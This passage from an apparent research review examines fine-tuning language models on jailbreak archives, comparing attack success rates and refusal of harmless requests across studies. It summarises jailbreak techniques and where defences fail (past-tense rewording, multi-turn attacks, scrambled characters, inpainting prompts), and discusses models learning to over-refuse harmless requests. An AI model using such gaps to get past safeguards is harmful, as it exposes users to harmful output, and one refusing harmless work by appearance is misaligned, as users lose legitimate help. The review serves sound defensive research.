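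The test attacks should include some from a method that no copy trained on and that none of the authors developed, because each paper so far reports that its own method protects best. Lee and colleagues found that their two-stage GFlowNet did. A year later, Yun and colleagues reported that about 31% of attacks from their new method, Active Attacks, got past a GFlowNet-tuned copy, while 0.07% of GFlowNet attacks got past a copy tuned on Active Attacks. Newer methods may be better, but authors also tend to tune their own method more carefully than the ones they compare it with.

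It would also help to vary the judge. In all three experiments, a version of Llama Guard both rewards the attackers during training and grades the final tests, so an attack that exploits its errors is rewarded in training and counted as a success in testing. When Kwon and colleagues graded attacks on the untuned target with ShieldGemma instead, the GFlowNet methods' ASRs stayed above 90%, while Jailbreak-R1's fell from 7.4% to 2.6%. They don't report ShieldGemma results for the tuned copies.

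Even a perfectly matched comparison of this kind would cover a narrow range of models and attacks. The copies in these tests had between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and the attacks were single messages, mostly a sentence or two long. All of the attacks were also replayed, so the 0.8% for Stable-GFlowNet's attacks on its own copy could rise if the attacker trained against that copy from the beginning, as happened when Samvelyan and colleagues repeated their search.

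A fair comparison also has to include harmless requests, because a copy that refused everything would have an ASR of 0% against every method and appear the best protected.

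## How much of the gain is refusing more of everything?

A model that refuses every request defeats every attack, so a lower ASR is an improvement only if the model still answers harmless requests about as often as before. The best check uses harmless requests that resemble attacks, because an over-cautious model will probably refuse those first. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) even limits the term over-refusal to refusals of requests that sound harmful but aren't.

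### How an archive can teach the wrong rule

If every prompt in the fine-tuning data is paired with a refusal, a model can fit the data perfectly by refusing everything. With the stock refusal sentence that Kwon and colleagues describe, the model could predict every training answer without using the prompt. With refusals written for each prompt, like those Samvelyan and colleagues used, the model's output may have to depend on the topic, but the data still contains no requests that the model should answer.

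A short fine-tuning run could teach a helpful model a shortcut, such as refusing all role play, but is unlikely to make it refuse everything. Every role-play prompt in a Rainbow Teaming archive is meant to draw out something harmful, so "refuse role play" fits the training data as well as "refuse harmful requests" does. The model could likewise learn to refuse prompts that contain slang, misspellings or uncommon dialects, although many people write that way. Many GFlowNet attacks begin with verbs such as "compose" or "create", as do ordinary writing tasks.

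Harmless prompts in the same styles would separate these rules. Suppose half the role-play prompts in the training data are harmful and paired with refusals, and the other half are harmless and paired with answers. A model that recognises only the role play can do no better than give refusal a 50% chance each time, so its average loss on the decision whether to refuse is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. A model that recognises the harmful purpose can get that loss close to zero. If the archive contains only attacks, both models can get close to zero, so the training loss doesn't favour the better rule.

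### Two models with the same ASR

The counts below are invented. Models A and B are two fine-tuned versions of the same target, and all the attacks use role play.

| Test | Untuned target | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers to 200 role-play attacks | 180 (90%) | 4 (2%) | 4 (2%) |
| Refusals of 200 harmless role-play requests | 0 | 6 (3%) | 130 (65%) |
| Refusals of 200 harmless plain questions | 0 | 2 (1%) | 2 (1%) |

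Models A and B perform alike on the attacks and the plain questions. They differ only on the harmless role-play requests, which B refuses so often that it has become useless for much of interactive fiction.

Refusal rates on harmless lookalikes also give a rough estimate of how much of the gain comes from refusing by appearance. If B refuses 65% of role-play prompts whatever they ask for, that would lower the ASR from 90% to about 32% (0.90 × 0.35). B would need to recognise harm only for the rest of the fall, from 32% to 2%. For A, refusing by appearance would lower the ASR only to 87%. When the tuned ASR is close to zero, the share of the fall that appearance could explain is roughly the refusal rate on harmless lookalikes. The estimate assumes that the model reacts to the style equally often in harmful and harmless prompts.

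### What the archive studies measured

Samvelyan and colleagues found that scores on school mathematics, exam questions and helpfulness, as measured by a reward model, barely changed after fine-tuning. Lee and colleagues found no significant change on six general benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models. Yun and colleagues also used six benchmarks, and their tuned copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B did slightly better than the original on five. Its MMLU score, for example, rose from 43.2% to 43.6%.

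These results show that fine-tuning didn't damage the models' general abilities, but they provide little evidence about over-refusal. Most of the benchmarks are multiple-choice tests, which researchers usually score by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the listed answers. A model scored this way can't refuse. School mathematics problems may let the model write its own answer, but they have little in common with role-play attacks.

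Specialised tests for over-refusal use harmless requests that sound dangerous. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of asking how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. XSTest (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2024) has 250 such prompts, along with harmful ones for contrast. OR-Bench (Cui and colleagues, 2025) is newer and larger. None of the four archive studies includes either test, or any other over-refusal test, in its main results.

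Some of the attack results limit how much blanket refusal there can be. When Samvelyan and colleagues ran a new search against their tuned model, 39% of the archived prompts succeeded, so the model can't have been refusing everything in Rainbow Teaming's ten styles. The near-perfect results in the cross-attack tests don't rule out blanket refusal. Yun and colleagues report that their tuned copy of Llama-3.2-3B defended against 100% of the attacks in all three runs, but a model that never answers would get the same score. They ran general benchmarks only on the Qwen copy.

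Testing for over-refusal also requires a judge, and the result depends on how that judge defines refusal. *SafeConstellations* (2025) distinguishes direct refusals from indirect ones, where the model offers alternatives without answering the question. A judge that checks only for phrases such as "I can't" would miss the indirect kind. *Revisiting Over-refusal* uses GPT-5.1 as its judge, with a prompt stating that each request is harmless. If the test set contained a harmful request, the judge would count a correct refusal as a mistake.

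The system prompt can also change the over-refusal rate. *AOR-Bench* (2026), a test for models that take spoken requests, found noticeably different rates for the same model under three system prompts. Tests before and after fine-tuning therefore have to use the same system prompt.

### WildJailbreak and its harmless lookalikes

In *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), Jiang and colleagues tested what harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones add to safety training. Their attack method, WildTeaming, starts with tactics that real users had tried. From two public collections of chatbot conversations, they kept about 16,850 single-message prompts that had drawn harmful answers from a lightly safety-trained model. They identified 35 tactics by reading about 200 of these prompts, then used GPT-4 to search the whole set for these and new ones. After merging similar tactics, they had 5,688, such as opening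 with a content warning or disguising harm as humour.

WildTeaming makes an attack by having a language model rewrite a plain harmful request using several randomly chosen tactics. Two classifiers then discard rewrites that have drifted off topic or lost their harmful purpose. Against Vicuna-7B, WildTeaming succeeded on 93% of requests and PAIR on 94%, but WildTeaming was much better at finding several different attacks for one request. Its success rate, averaged over targets of one to five distinct successes within 30 tries, was 88%, compared with 60% for PAIR.

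Jiang and colleagues used the method to build WildJailbreak, a training set of 262,000 prompts with four parts:

- **Direct harmful requests** (about 50,000), paired with refusals.
- **Direct harmless requests** (about 50,000) that share keywords or sensitive topics with harmful ones, such as a question about avoiding bacteria in raw sushi.
- **Jailbreaks** (about 83,000), which are harmful requests rewritten with two to seven tactics and paired with refusals.
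- **Harmless jailbreak lookalikes** (about 79,000), which are harmless requests rewritten with the same method and paired with answers.

They then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 300,000 ordinary instruction examples plus different parts of WildJailbreak. The table gives attack success rates (ASRs) for three kinds of attack and refusal rates for two kinds of harmless request. The HarmBench prompts here are direct harmful requests, and DAN is a family of jailbreak templates written by people. The WildJailbreak test prompts were not in the training data.

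| Safety data added | ASR: HarmBench | ASR: WildJailbreak | ASR: DAN | Refusals: XSTest | Refusals: jailbreak lookalikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 66.0% | 8.4% | 0.8% |
| All four parts | 3.1% | 1.7% | 14.0% | 8.8% | 1.6% |
| Both harmful parts | 5.7% | 0.2% | 36.7% | 10.0% | 54.4% |
| Direct, harmful and harmless | 1.9% | 57.5% | 43.7% | 6.4% | 1.2% |
| Direct, harmful only | 5.0% | 58.2% | 49.3% | 10.4% | 2.0% |
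| Jailbreaks and lookalikes | 20.8% | 2.5% | 16.0% | 6.8% | 2.8% |
| Jailbreaks only | 32.1% | 1.0% | 44.3% | 7.2% | 54.8% |

The model trained only on jailbreaks most closely resembles one tuned on an attack archive. It blocked 99% of new WildJailbreak attacks, but it also refused 137 of the 250 harmless lookalikes, while the model without safety data refused two. By the estimate from the invented example, refusing prompts because they look like attacks could explain more than half of the jailbreak-only model's drop in attack success rate. When the training data also includes harmless lookalikes, that share falls to about 3%.

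XSTest did not detect the problem. The jailbreaks-only model refused a smaller share of XSTest's harmless prompts (7.2%) than the model trained on all four parts (8.8%), probably because XSTest's prompts are plainly worded. The two models also scored similarly on general measures. On AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers to ordinary instructions with those of a reference model, their win rates were 73.5% and 74.6%. Researchers who used only these tests would have concluded that training on jailbreaks alone was safe.

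Every model in the table had trained on 300,000 ordinary helpful examples, and these did not prevent the problem. Adding such data, as Samvelyan and colleagues proposed, might not stop a model from refusing harmless role play. Some of the helpful examples probably have to look like attacks to prevent that.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that training only on harmful requests makes models overcautious, but their figures show a large effect only for jailbreaks. Training on direct harmful requests alone raised refusals on XSTest by two points, or five prompts, over the model without safety data. The ordinary training examples presumably include many plain requests with helpful answers but few written like jailbreaks, so only the jailbreak style was a reliable sign that the model should refuse.

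### Do harmless examples weaken the protection?

Training on harmless lookalikes as well as jailbreaks raised the ASR on WildJailbreak's own attacks slightly, from 1.0% to 2.5%. But it lowered the ASR on DAN, which comes from another source, from 44.3% to 16.0%, and on HarmBench's direct requests from 32.1% to 20.8%. One explanation is that the model can't rely on style, so it has to learn what harmful requests have in common, which also helps against unfamiliar attacks.

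Jiang and colleagues give a single figure for each mix, with no measure of variation across repeated runs. The mixes with lookalikes may also have been larger. The chatbot conversations may have included DAN prompts, so DAN isn't a clean test of unfamiliar attacks.

The effect on archive-tuned models could be much smaller than in this experiment. Samvelyan and colleagues trained a chat model on only 1,200 prompts, whereas Jiang and colleagues started from a base model and used tens of thousands of jailbreaks. Few people would wrap a harmless question in up to seven jailbreak tactics, as Jiang and colleagues' lookalikes do, so the 54.8% overstates the effect on everyday use. Refusing harmless prompts written in slang or dialect would affect far more users.

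Researchers could directly test whether fine-tuning makes a model refuse more harmless requests, and the test would take little work. They could use Rainbow Teaming's mutator to rewrite harmless requests in each of the ten attack styles, then compare refusal rates before and after fine-tuning. Because the mutator's phrasing could become a cue for refusal, the test should also include harmless role play and slang written by people.

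### Newer evidence on the trade-off

Current models that refuse more harmless requests don't seem to be safer. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) tested 21 models and found almost no correlation between how often they refused harmless requests and how often they complied with harmful ones (r = −0.03). On OR-Bench, over-refusal ranged from 0.26% to 40.70%, while several models had harmful compliance close to zero. A high over-refusal rate is therefore neither necessary for safety nor a reliable sign of it. With this few models, though, the data are also compatible with a moderate correlation in either direction, from roughly −0.46 to 0.41.

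A comparison between models also doesn't show what happens when one model gets more safety training. Some developers may train models that are better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, which would hide a trade-off within each model. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* warns that stronger safety training can also make a model refuse more harmless requests that sound toxic.

Some newer training methods penalise unnecessary refusals directly. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026), the reward on harmless prompts is the average of two scores, one for helpfulness and one from a judge that checks whether the model refused. OpenAI used a similar safeguard when training GPT-5.6 against prompt injections, by requiring the model to also finish the user's task. These rewards discourage refusal only on the kinds of harmless prompt that appear in training.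 If those are all plainly worded, the model could still learn to refuse harmless requests that look like jailbreaks.

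## Do the gains hold against attack styles outside the search space?

The attacks in the cross-attack tests came from different methods, but nearly all were single messages in ordinary English. A harder test would use an attack style that never appears in the training data. The most direct way to do this is to withhold one style from an archive, train the target model on the rest, and test it on the withheld style. A brief search found no study that does this with a fine-tuned model, although a few experiments come close.

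### Withholding one style from the grid

Researchers could withhold role play from Rainbow Teaming's ten-by-ten grid by running the search with the other nine attack styles, fine-tuning the target model on the prompts from those 90 cells, and testing it on the ten role-play cells from runs that use all ten styles. Samvelyan and colleagues made fifteen runs, and the same number of each kind here would supply 1,350 training prompts and 150 test prompts. Repeating this for every style would require ten fine-tuned models.

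Deleting the role-play cells from finished archives would be easier but less reliable. Because the mutator rewrites existing prompts, a role-play pretext can survive in a prompt filed under slang. Researchers would have to remove the role-play style before the search starts and then check the remaining cells with a classifier.

They would also need a comparison model trained on 1,350 prompts from all ten styles. Suppose role play succeeds 90% of the time on the untuned target and 1% of the time on the comparison model. If it succeeds 5% of the time on the model trained without role play, nearly all the protection has carried over. If it succeeds 60% of the time, the model has mostly learnt to resist each style separately. Even if none of the 150 prompts succeeded, the true success rate could be as high as about 2%.

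Even this would be a fairly easy test, because the same mutator would generate the training and test prompts in the same language and format. A cipher or a long conversation differs from the archive in more ways.

Researchers already use the design for detectors, which flag attacks but don't answer them, and the results vary widely. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tests a detector for attempts to extract a model's hidden instructions. The detector caught 99.98% of unfamiliar attacks on average, with no false alarms, when each of four attack families was withheld in turn. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024) tests probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. Their mean accuracy was typically below 70% when each of ten jailbreak methods was withheld in turn, and many did worse than random guessing. *Detecting Fluent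 Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) tests two detectors with thresholds tuned on the other attack families. Both had an F1 of around 0.5, on a scale up to 1 that accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms.

One likely reason for the spread is that attacks in some families have more in common than attacks in others. Attempts to extract hidden instructions all have the same goal, which a detector can learn to recognise, while jailbreaks have many goals and use many methods. Testing on withheld styles from the Rainbow Teaming grid might therefore give good results for styles that resemble the others, such as slang and uncommon dialects, and poor results for the rest.

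### Two experiments that come close

*MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned models on attacks from PAP, which rephrases a harmful request with one of 40 persuasion strategies, and then tested them with attack methods that don't use that list. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) before and after fine-tuning. The test used 40 requests from HarmBench, so each request counts for 2.5 percentage points.

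| Attack | Zephyr 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| PAP (used in training) | 87.5% → 2.5% | 45% → 2.5% |
| TAP, a branching version of PAIR | 85% → 5% | 47.5% → 15% |
| PAIR | 97.5% → 15% | 67.5% → 22.5% |
| AutoDAN, which evolves jailbreak prompts | 90% → 2.5% | 22.5% → 10% |
| Jailbreak templates written by people | 100% → 57.5% | 82.5% → 40% |
| GCG, which adds an optimised string of characters | 85% → 55% | 47.5% → 52.5% |

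Training on persuasion carried over well to other attacks in which a program writes fluent text. It helped much less against the human templates, and on Llama 3 it didn't help against GCG at all.

The pattern is less consistent on larger models. On Qwen2.5-14B, the success rate of the human templates fell from 100% to 2.5%, while PAIR's fell only from 82.5% to 50%. On Qwen2.5-32B, even the PAP attacks still worked on 35% of requests after fine-tuning, so that model's poor results against other attacks may mean that it hadn't learnt much.

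The other experiment resembles archive tuning more closely. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) used a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage. They gave it the opening of a harmful answer and had it fill in a prompt that might have led to that answer, a procedure called inpainting. For each of 100 harmful requests, they generated 1,000 prompts this way and kept the 16 that worked best on Llama 3 8B. The resulting 1,600 prompts are varied, fluent and selected for success, much like the 1,200 that Samvelyan and colleagues used.

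One of their models was trained on these prompts with no other technique. On a different set of 100 requests, the ASR of new inpainting prompts fell from 98% to 23%, PAIR's from 30% to 13%, and GCG's from 39% to 20%. But Best-of-N, which retries a request many times with random changes such as scrambled letters and odd capitals, still succeeded on 88% of requests, down from 99%.

In both experiments, fine-tuning on varied fluent prompts protected well against other fluent prompts but unevenly against attacks that tamper with the characters. GCG and Best-of-N are both outside Rainbow Teaming's search space, although its attack styles include misspellings, which might give some protection against scrambled letters.

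### Are new attacks made of old skills?

*Adversarial Déjà Vu* (Dabas, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) offers the more hopeful hypothesis that new jailbreaks largely recombine skills from earlier ones. If so, an archive would need to contain only the skills that future attacks will combine.

One study analysed 32 papers on attacks, published between November 2022 and November 2024. An automated pipeline compared disguised prompts with the original harmful requests and listed the skills behind each disguise, such as inventing an academic reason for asking. It found 16,901 skills, many of them near-duplicates.

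Dabas and colleagues then split the attacks by date, at 15 August 2024. They used the earlier attacks to build a dictionary of about 397 basic skills, chosen so that a weighted sum of a few entries can represent any other skill. For example, posing as a safety auditor might be represented as mostly an appeal to authority, with some academic pretext. On average, five to seven entries were enough to reconstruct a skill from a later attack. As more attacks were used to build the dictionary, its score for explaining unseen skills rose and then levelled off at about 4.3 to 4.4, presumably out of 5.

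Adversarial Skill Compositional Training (ASCoT) builds on this by rewriting harmful requests with several dictionary skills at once and training the target model on the results. Dabas and colleagues applied it to Llama 3.1 8B and Zephyr 7B. Their abstract reports substantially better resistance to unseen attacks, including ones spread over several messages, with few unnecessary refusals, but gives no attack success rates. According to the project page for *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, one of the tuned models resisted most attack families better than OpenAI's 2025 reasoning model o4-mini, while refusing unnecessarily at a similar rate.

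Splitting attacks by date has an advantage over withholding a style, because the researchers don't choose which attacks are new. Both target models also came out before the cutoff, so their developers can't have trained them on the later attacks. But attack papers build on one another, so attacks from late 2024 probably resemble those from early 2024 more than a determined attacker's next idea would. The split would also fail to fully separate earlier attacks from later ones if the language models that named and combined the skills had been trained on descriptions of the later attacks.

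### Explaining an attack and resisting it

The dictionary could explain every later attack without protecting a model against any of them, because reconstructing a skill from older skills only compares descriptions of attacks and doesn't involve the target model. The score also depends on how general the descriptions are. With entries as broad as "disguise the purpose" and "apply pressure", a very short dictionary could explain almost anything. WildTeaming has 5,688 tactics, compared with 397 entries here, which suggests that the number of skills depends heavily on how finely researchers divide them. It would be useful to test the dictionary on the wording of harmless prompts, because if it explains them equally well, a high score would be weak evidence about attacks.

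Rainbow Teaming provides a counterexample. After Samvelyan and colleagues tuned their model, a new search found attacks that it still answered, all from cells it had trained on. If the grid's labels are right, its categories fully describe these attacks.

Attackers can also combine skills in more ways than any training set can cover. The 397 skills form 78,606 pairs, which a large training set could cover, but also about 10 million sets of three and 80 billion sets of five. Whole attacks could draw on even larger sets, because the five to seven entries reconstruct just one skill and an attack may use several. The model therefore has to generalise from the combinations it trains on to the rest. According to the project page, defences against "one-trick prompts" fall short, and resisting sophisticated attacks requires training on deeper combinations. A model that can refuse each skill separately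 may therefore still fail when an attacker combines them.

The relevant evidence is how the ASCoT models perform on attacks from after the cutoff. If they do better than models trained on the same amount of data with fewer skills, then variety in the training data helps protect against new attacks. Dabas and colleagues report that covering more skills is key, not just adding more data. This fits Kwon and colleagues' comparison of the two GFlowNet methods.

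Results from Hu and colleagues support part of this. When they raised the number of different training prompts per request from 1 to 16, the ASR of inpainting fell from 54% to 22%. Quantity and variety increased together, so their effects can't be separated. In another test, they used 16 prompts per request and compared the most effective prompts with the least effective. When the models were equally willing to answer harmless requests, the one trained on effective prompts resisted 78% of inpainting attacks, compared with 39% for the one trained on ineffective prompts. Training on a single effective prompt per request led to 46% resistance, which was also higher than training on 16 ineffective ones. Covering a skill with ineffective prompts may therefore add little, even if it fills a gap in the dictionary.

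### What happened after training on one family

The clearest early evidence that protection can be limited to the attacks used in training comes from R2D2, a much narrower method introduced in *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024). R2D2 trains a model only against GCG, which appends a string of characters to a harmful request and repeatedly swaps tokens in that string to make a compliant answer more likely. GCG took about 20 minutes to produce one attack on a model with 7 billion parameters, too slow for ordinary training.

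R2D2 avoids starting from scratch by keeping a pool of 180 attacks. At each step of training:

1. It draws eight attacks from the pool and improves them with five rounds of GCG against the current model.
2. It updates the model to make the harmful answer less likely and a fixed refusal more likely.
3. It also trains the model on ordinary conversations to keep it useful.

The training method replaces a fifth of its attack pool every 50 steps to keep the attacks varied. Mazeika and colleagues trained Mistral 7B this way for 500 steps and compared the result with Zephyr 7B, an assistant built from the same base model.

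| Attack | ASR on Zephyr 7B | ASR on R2D2 |
|---|---|---|
| GCG (used in training) | 69.5% | 5.5% |
| Jailbreak templates written by people | 66.0% | 13.6% |
| AutoDAN | 75.0% | 17.0% |
| PAP | 32.9% | 24.3% |
| PAIR | 58.8% | 48.0% |
| TAP | 66.5% | 60.8% |

GCG's success rate fell even though it optimised its strings against the tuned model, so the tuning does protect against a renewed GCG search. The success rates of PAIR and TAP, which rewrite requests in fluent language, fell little. The R2D2 model answered only 1% of HarmBench's 200 standard requests when asked directly, but 76.5% when attacked with TAP. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that training may need to include several diverse attacks.

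*MixAT* later reported different results for the released R2D2 model. PAIR succeeded on only 7.5% of 40 requests and TAP on 15%, while PAP succeeded on 65%. The requests and probably the attack settings differed between the studies, but each found at least one fluent attack that worked on most requests.

*Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* (Yu, Do and colleagues, 2025) applied R2D2 to another version of Mistral 7B. PAIR's ASR fell from 69.7% to 39.5%, but ordinary fine-tuning to refuse undisguised harmful requests lowered it to 43.4%, so training on GCG may have contributed only about four points of the drop. GCG's ASR was 57.5% after ordinary refusal training and 22.7% after R2D2.

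The released R2D2 model also became very cautious. Dékány and colleagues found that it answered 33.6% of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts, compared with 98.8% for Zephyr. PAP still succeeded on 26 of 40 harmful requests, so refusing more did not make up for the attack styles missing from its training.

### Harmful requests in the past tense

Refusal training can also leave gaps against attacks much simpler than an optimised string. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) used GPT-3.5 Turbo to reword 100 harmful requests as questions about how people did such things in the past. They allowed up to 20 attempts per request and counted the attack as successful if any attempt produced a harmful answer.

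With GPT-4 as the judge, ASR rose from 1% for direct requests to 88% for GPT-4o, from 0% to 53% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and from 0% to 27% for Llama 3 8B. It rose from 23% to 98% for the R2D2 model, so training against optimised strings gave no visible protection here. With Llama 3 70B, a stricter judge, ASR was 65% for GPT-4o and 56% for R2D2, so some of the answers GPT-4 counted as successful attacks may have been harmless historical information.

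The number of attempts accounts for part of the effect. On GPT-4o, a single attempt worked for 57% of requests. If every request had an independent 57% chance on each attempt, nearly all would have succeeded within 20 attempts, so some must have been much harder than others. Requests for disinformation or harassment failed more often, which Andriushchenko and Flammarion attribute to words that reveal the purpose in any tense. Rewording requests in the future tense worked less well, with an ASR of 61% on GPT-4o.

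They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense rewordings of 50 requests, each paired with a refusal, and tested it on the other 50 requests. They varied the amount of ordinary conversation in the training data and measured over-refusal on 100 harmless requests about similar topics.

| Share of refusals in the training data | ASR in the past tense | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
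| No fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

This experiment adds a missing attack style to the training data, whereas the withheld-style test would remove one. After training on a few hundred examples, the model also refused new requests in the same style. It could evidently learn to recognise harmful questions about the past, but its earlier training hadn't taught it to. A known gap in an archive can therefore be filled with a small amount of data, though a model that resisted every attack also refused over a fifth of the harmless requests.

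Rainbow Teaming's styles include historical scenarios, so a model tuned on its archive might resist past-tense requests better than R2D2 did. None of the archive studies reports testing this.

OpenAI's first reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before answering, had the same weakness. The past-tense ASR was 84% for o1-mini and 78% for o1-preview, although Andriushchenko and Flammarion note that many answers were less specific and less useful to an attacker. OpenAI's input filters blocked 78% of the present-tense requests but only 27% of the past-tense ones. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures don't describe current systems. In February 2026, Hu and colleagues still listed past-tense rewording and translation as gaps in adversarial training, but they didn't test either in their main experiments.

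### Attacks spread over several messages

Archive methods that use single messages don't search conversations, where an attacker can spread a harmful request over several messages. A target trained on single prompts has no examples of refusing partway through a conversation.

In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), expert human testers attacked four defences through a chat interface and succeeded markedly more often than six automated attacks. Their successful attacks form a public dataset of 537 conversations with 2,912 prompts. One defence used unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, but the testers recovered some of that knowledge through conversation.

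The human attacks were both spread over several messages and written by experts, so the comparison can't show how much each difference contributed. An expert limited to one message might also have beaten the automated attacks. To separate the effects, the same testers could attack the same models with one message and with several. The comparison also didn't include a model tuned on a varied archive, so it suggests that such models may have a gap but doesn't measure it.

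Dabas and colleagues' multi-message result for ASCoT suggests the opposite. If training on rewritten single prompts protects a model in conversations, the model must have learnt something more general than the form of its training data. To judge how much it learnt, we need to know how low the ASR fell and whether the attacker could adjust each message to the tuned model's replies. Replaying stored conversations would be a weaker test, because the attacker's stored messages may not fit those replies.

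### Training on perturbed activations

Some methods try to avoid relying on a list of attack styles by changing the model's internal activations during training. Activations are the numbers that each layer computes from a prompt and passes to the next layer, and a prompt can affect the answer only through them. If training prepares a model for every way an attack might shift its activations, it should not matter whether the attacker used role play or a cipher.

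In latent adversarial training (LAT), which Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, proposed for language models, the attack is a small vector δ added to the activations h. Training for refusals alternates between two steps:

- **Attack:** find the δ, up to a set size, that makes a harmful answer most likely given h + δ.
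- **Defence:** adjust the model's weights so that it refuses even with δ in place.

Continuous adversarial training (CAT) does the same with the vectors that represent the input tokens. Neither method needs to find a prompt that produces the perturbation, so both can cover shifts that no archived prompt causes. But the search usually starts from plain harmful requests and limits the size of the perturbation or the number of steps. An attack that moves the activations further, or along a path the search rarely takes, is still outside what the model trained on.

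Yu and colleagues' refusal-feature adversarial training (ReFAT) replaces the search for δ with one calculated change. They average the model's activations for harmful requests and subtract the average for harmless ones. The difference, which they call the refusal feature, is a direction in activation space that indicates how harmful the model represents a request to be.

Suppose each activation has two numbers and the refusal feature points along the first. Removing the feature from a harmful request at (3, 2) gives (0, 2), which makes the request seem much less harmful to the model but leaves the rest of its content the same. ReFAT does this to harmful requests at random during training and trains the model to refuse them anyway. It recomputes the feature every four steps because training changes the activations.

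Yu and colleagues have direct evidence that attacks work this way. In three models, successful attacks by GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and human templates all shifted activations in roughly the direction that weakens the refusal feature. Restoring the feature to its usual value for the original request sharply reduced the success rates of all four attacks. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024) reaches a compatible conclusion by examining the weights. Fine-tuning changes the weights in ways that separate plainly unsafe prompts from safe ones, but these changes affect jailbreak prompts much as they affect safe ones, and the stronger the attack, the closer the resemblance.

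All four attacks are held out for ReFAT, which trains on undisguised harmful requests. The table gives the results for Mistral 7B. "Refusal training" uses the same requests without changing activations.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | Human templates | XSTest prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | 69.7% | 77.4% | 72.9% | 92.4% |
| Refusal training | 57.5% | 43.4% | 50.1% | 15.3% | 88.4% |
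| R2D2 | 22.7% | 39.5% | 27.4% | 19.2% | 80.0% |
| CAT | 19.9% | 45.7% | 32.4% | 10.1% | 83.6% |
| ReFAT | 16.6% | 21.8% | 28.5% | 6.5% | 88.4% |

Compared with refusal training, ReFAT halved PAIR's attack success rate and cut GCG's by more than two-thirds, without refusing more of the XSTest prompts. Its training data included other XSTest prompts, which probably helped keep refusals down. ReFAT also needs only about one and a half forward passes per training step, while R2D2 needs over 2,500.

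ReFAT doesn't need a list of attack styles, but it still depends on which kinds of language its examples include. On Llama 3, some GCG attacks worked by pushing the model into answering in Italian or colloquial English. Yu and colleagues suggest that the refusal feature fails there because they calculated it from instructions in standard English, and they propose using more varied instructions.

Other groups have found larger gaps in this kind of training. Dékány and colleagues attacked a released LAT version of Llama 3 8B and found ASRs of 0% for GCG, 20% for PAIR and 25% for human templates. When they trained their own LAT model with the public code, the ASRs were 17.5%, 37.5% and 52.5%. PAIR succeeded against their CAT model on 70% of requests, about the same as against the untuned model, although GCG succeeded on only 7.5%. Yu and colleagues had found that CAT cut PAIR's ASR on the same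 model from 29.9% to 16.1%, so a method's results can depend heavily on who trains and attacks the model.

The most serious failures came from the inpainting prompts. Hu and colleagues tested several defences on Llama 3 8B. The last column of the table gives the share of requests on which at least one of five attacks succeeded, including direct requests, which the table does not show separately.

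| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Inpainting | Any of five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| LAT | 9% | 15% | 0% | 94% | 94% |
| Inpainting prompts only | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% |
| Inpainting prompts with CAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% |

CAT and LAT stopped every Best-of-N attack, but nearly all the inpainting attacks still worked. The model trained only on varied prompts was instead weak against Best-of-N. Hu and colleagues attribute this to two sources of error. Perturbing activations trains a model against the worst changes close to each training prompt, but leaves it exposed to natural prompts far from all of them. Varied prompts cover those distant regions but not the changes around each prompt.

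Combining the two, a method called distributional adversarial training, lowered the share of requests on which any attack worked to 36%. The inpainting column isn't a held-out test for this model, since the model's training prompts came from the same generator. Best-of-N is a held-out test, because no training prompt had scrambled letters, and its success rate fell from 88% to zero. *MixAT* found a similar benefit from adding perturbations to its 40 persuasion strategies. On Zephyr, this cut the ASR of human templates from 57.5% to 5% and of GCG from 55% to 12.5%, and PAIR no longer succeeded on any of the 40 requests.

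But the combined methods refuse more harmless requests. Adding perturbations to the persuasion prompts lowered Zephyr's answer rate on XSTest from 94% to 74% and Llama 3 8B's from 84% to 40%. Hu and colleagues' model, trained on inpainting prompts with CAT, answered 46% of XSTest prompts, compared with 54% without CAT and 66% before any of this training. Some of the gain against unfamiliar attacks may therefore come from general caution. Neither study shows how much, because neither tests harmless prompts written in the style of the attacks.

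*Steering Beyond the Support*, a 2026 machine-learning conference paper, studies defences that adjust a model's activations while it is answering, instead of fine-tuning it. It notes that these defences fail on unseen attacks when they learn from a fixed set of jailbreaks, and proposes simulating jailbroken activations without using any known attack strategy. Like LAT and ReFAT, this method would need testing on natural prompts as varied as the inpainting ones, because GCG's low success rates against CAT and LAT did not predict how the two would do against inpainting prompts.

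## What happens when search and training are repeated?

After Samvelyan and colleagues fine-tuned their target model, 39% of the prompts from a new search still succeeded. A natural next step is to train on those prompts too, search again, and continue until the search finds few prompts that succeed.

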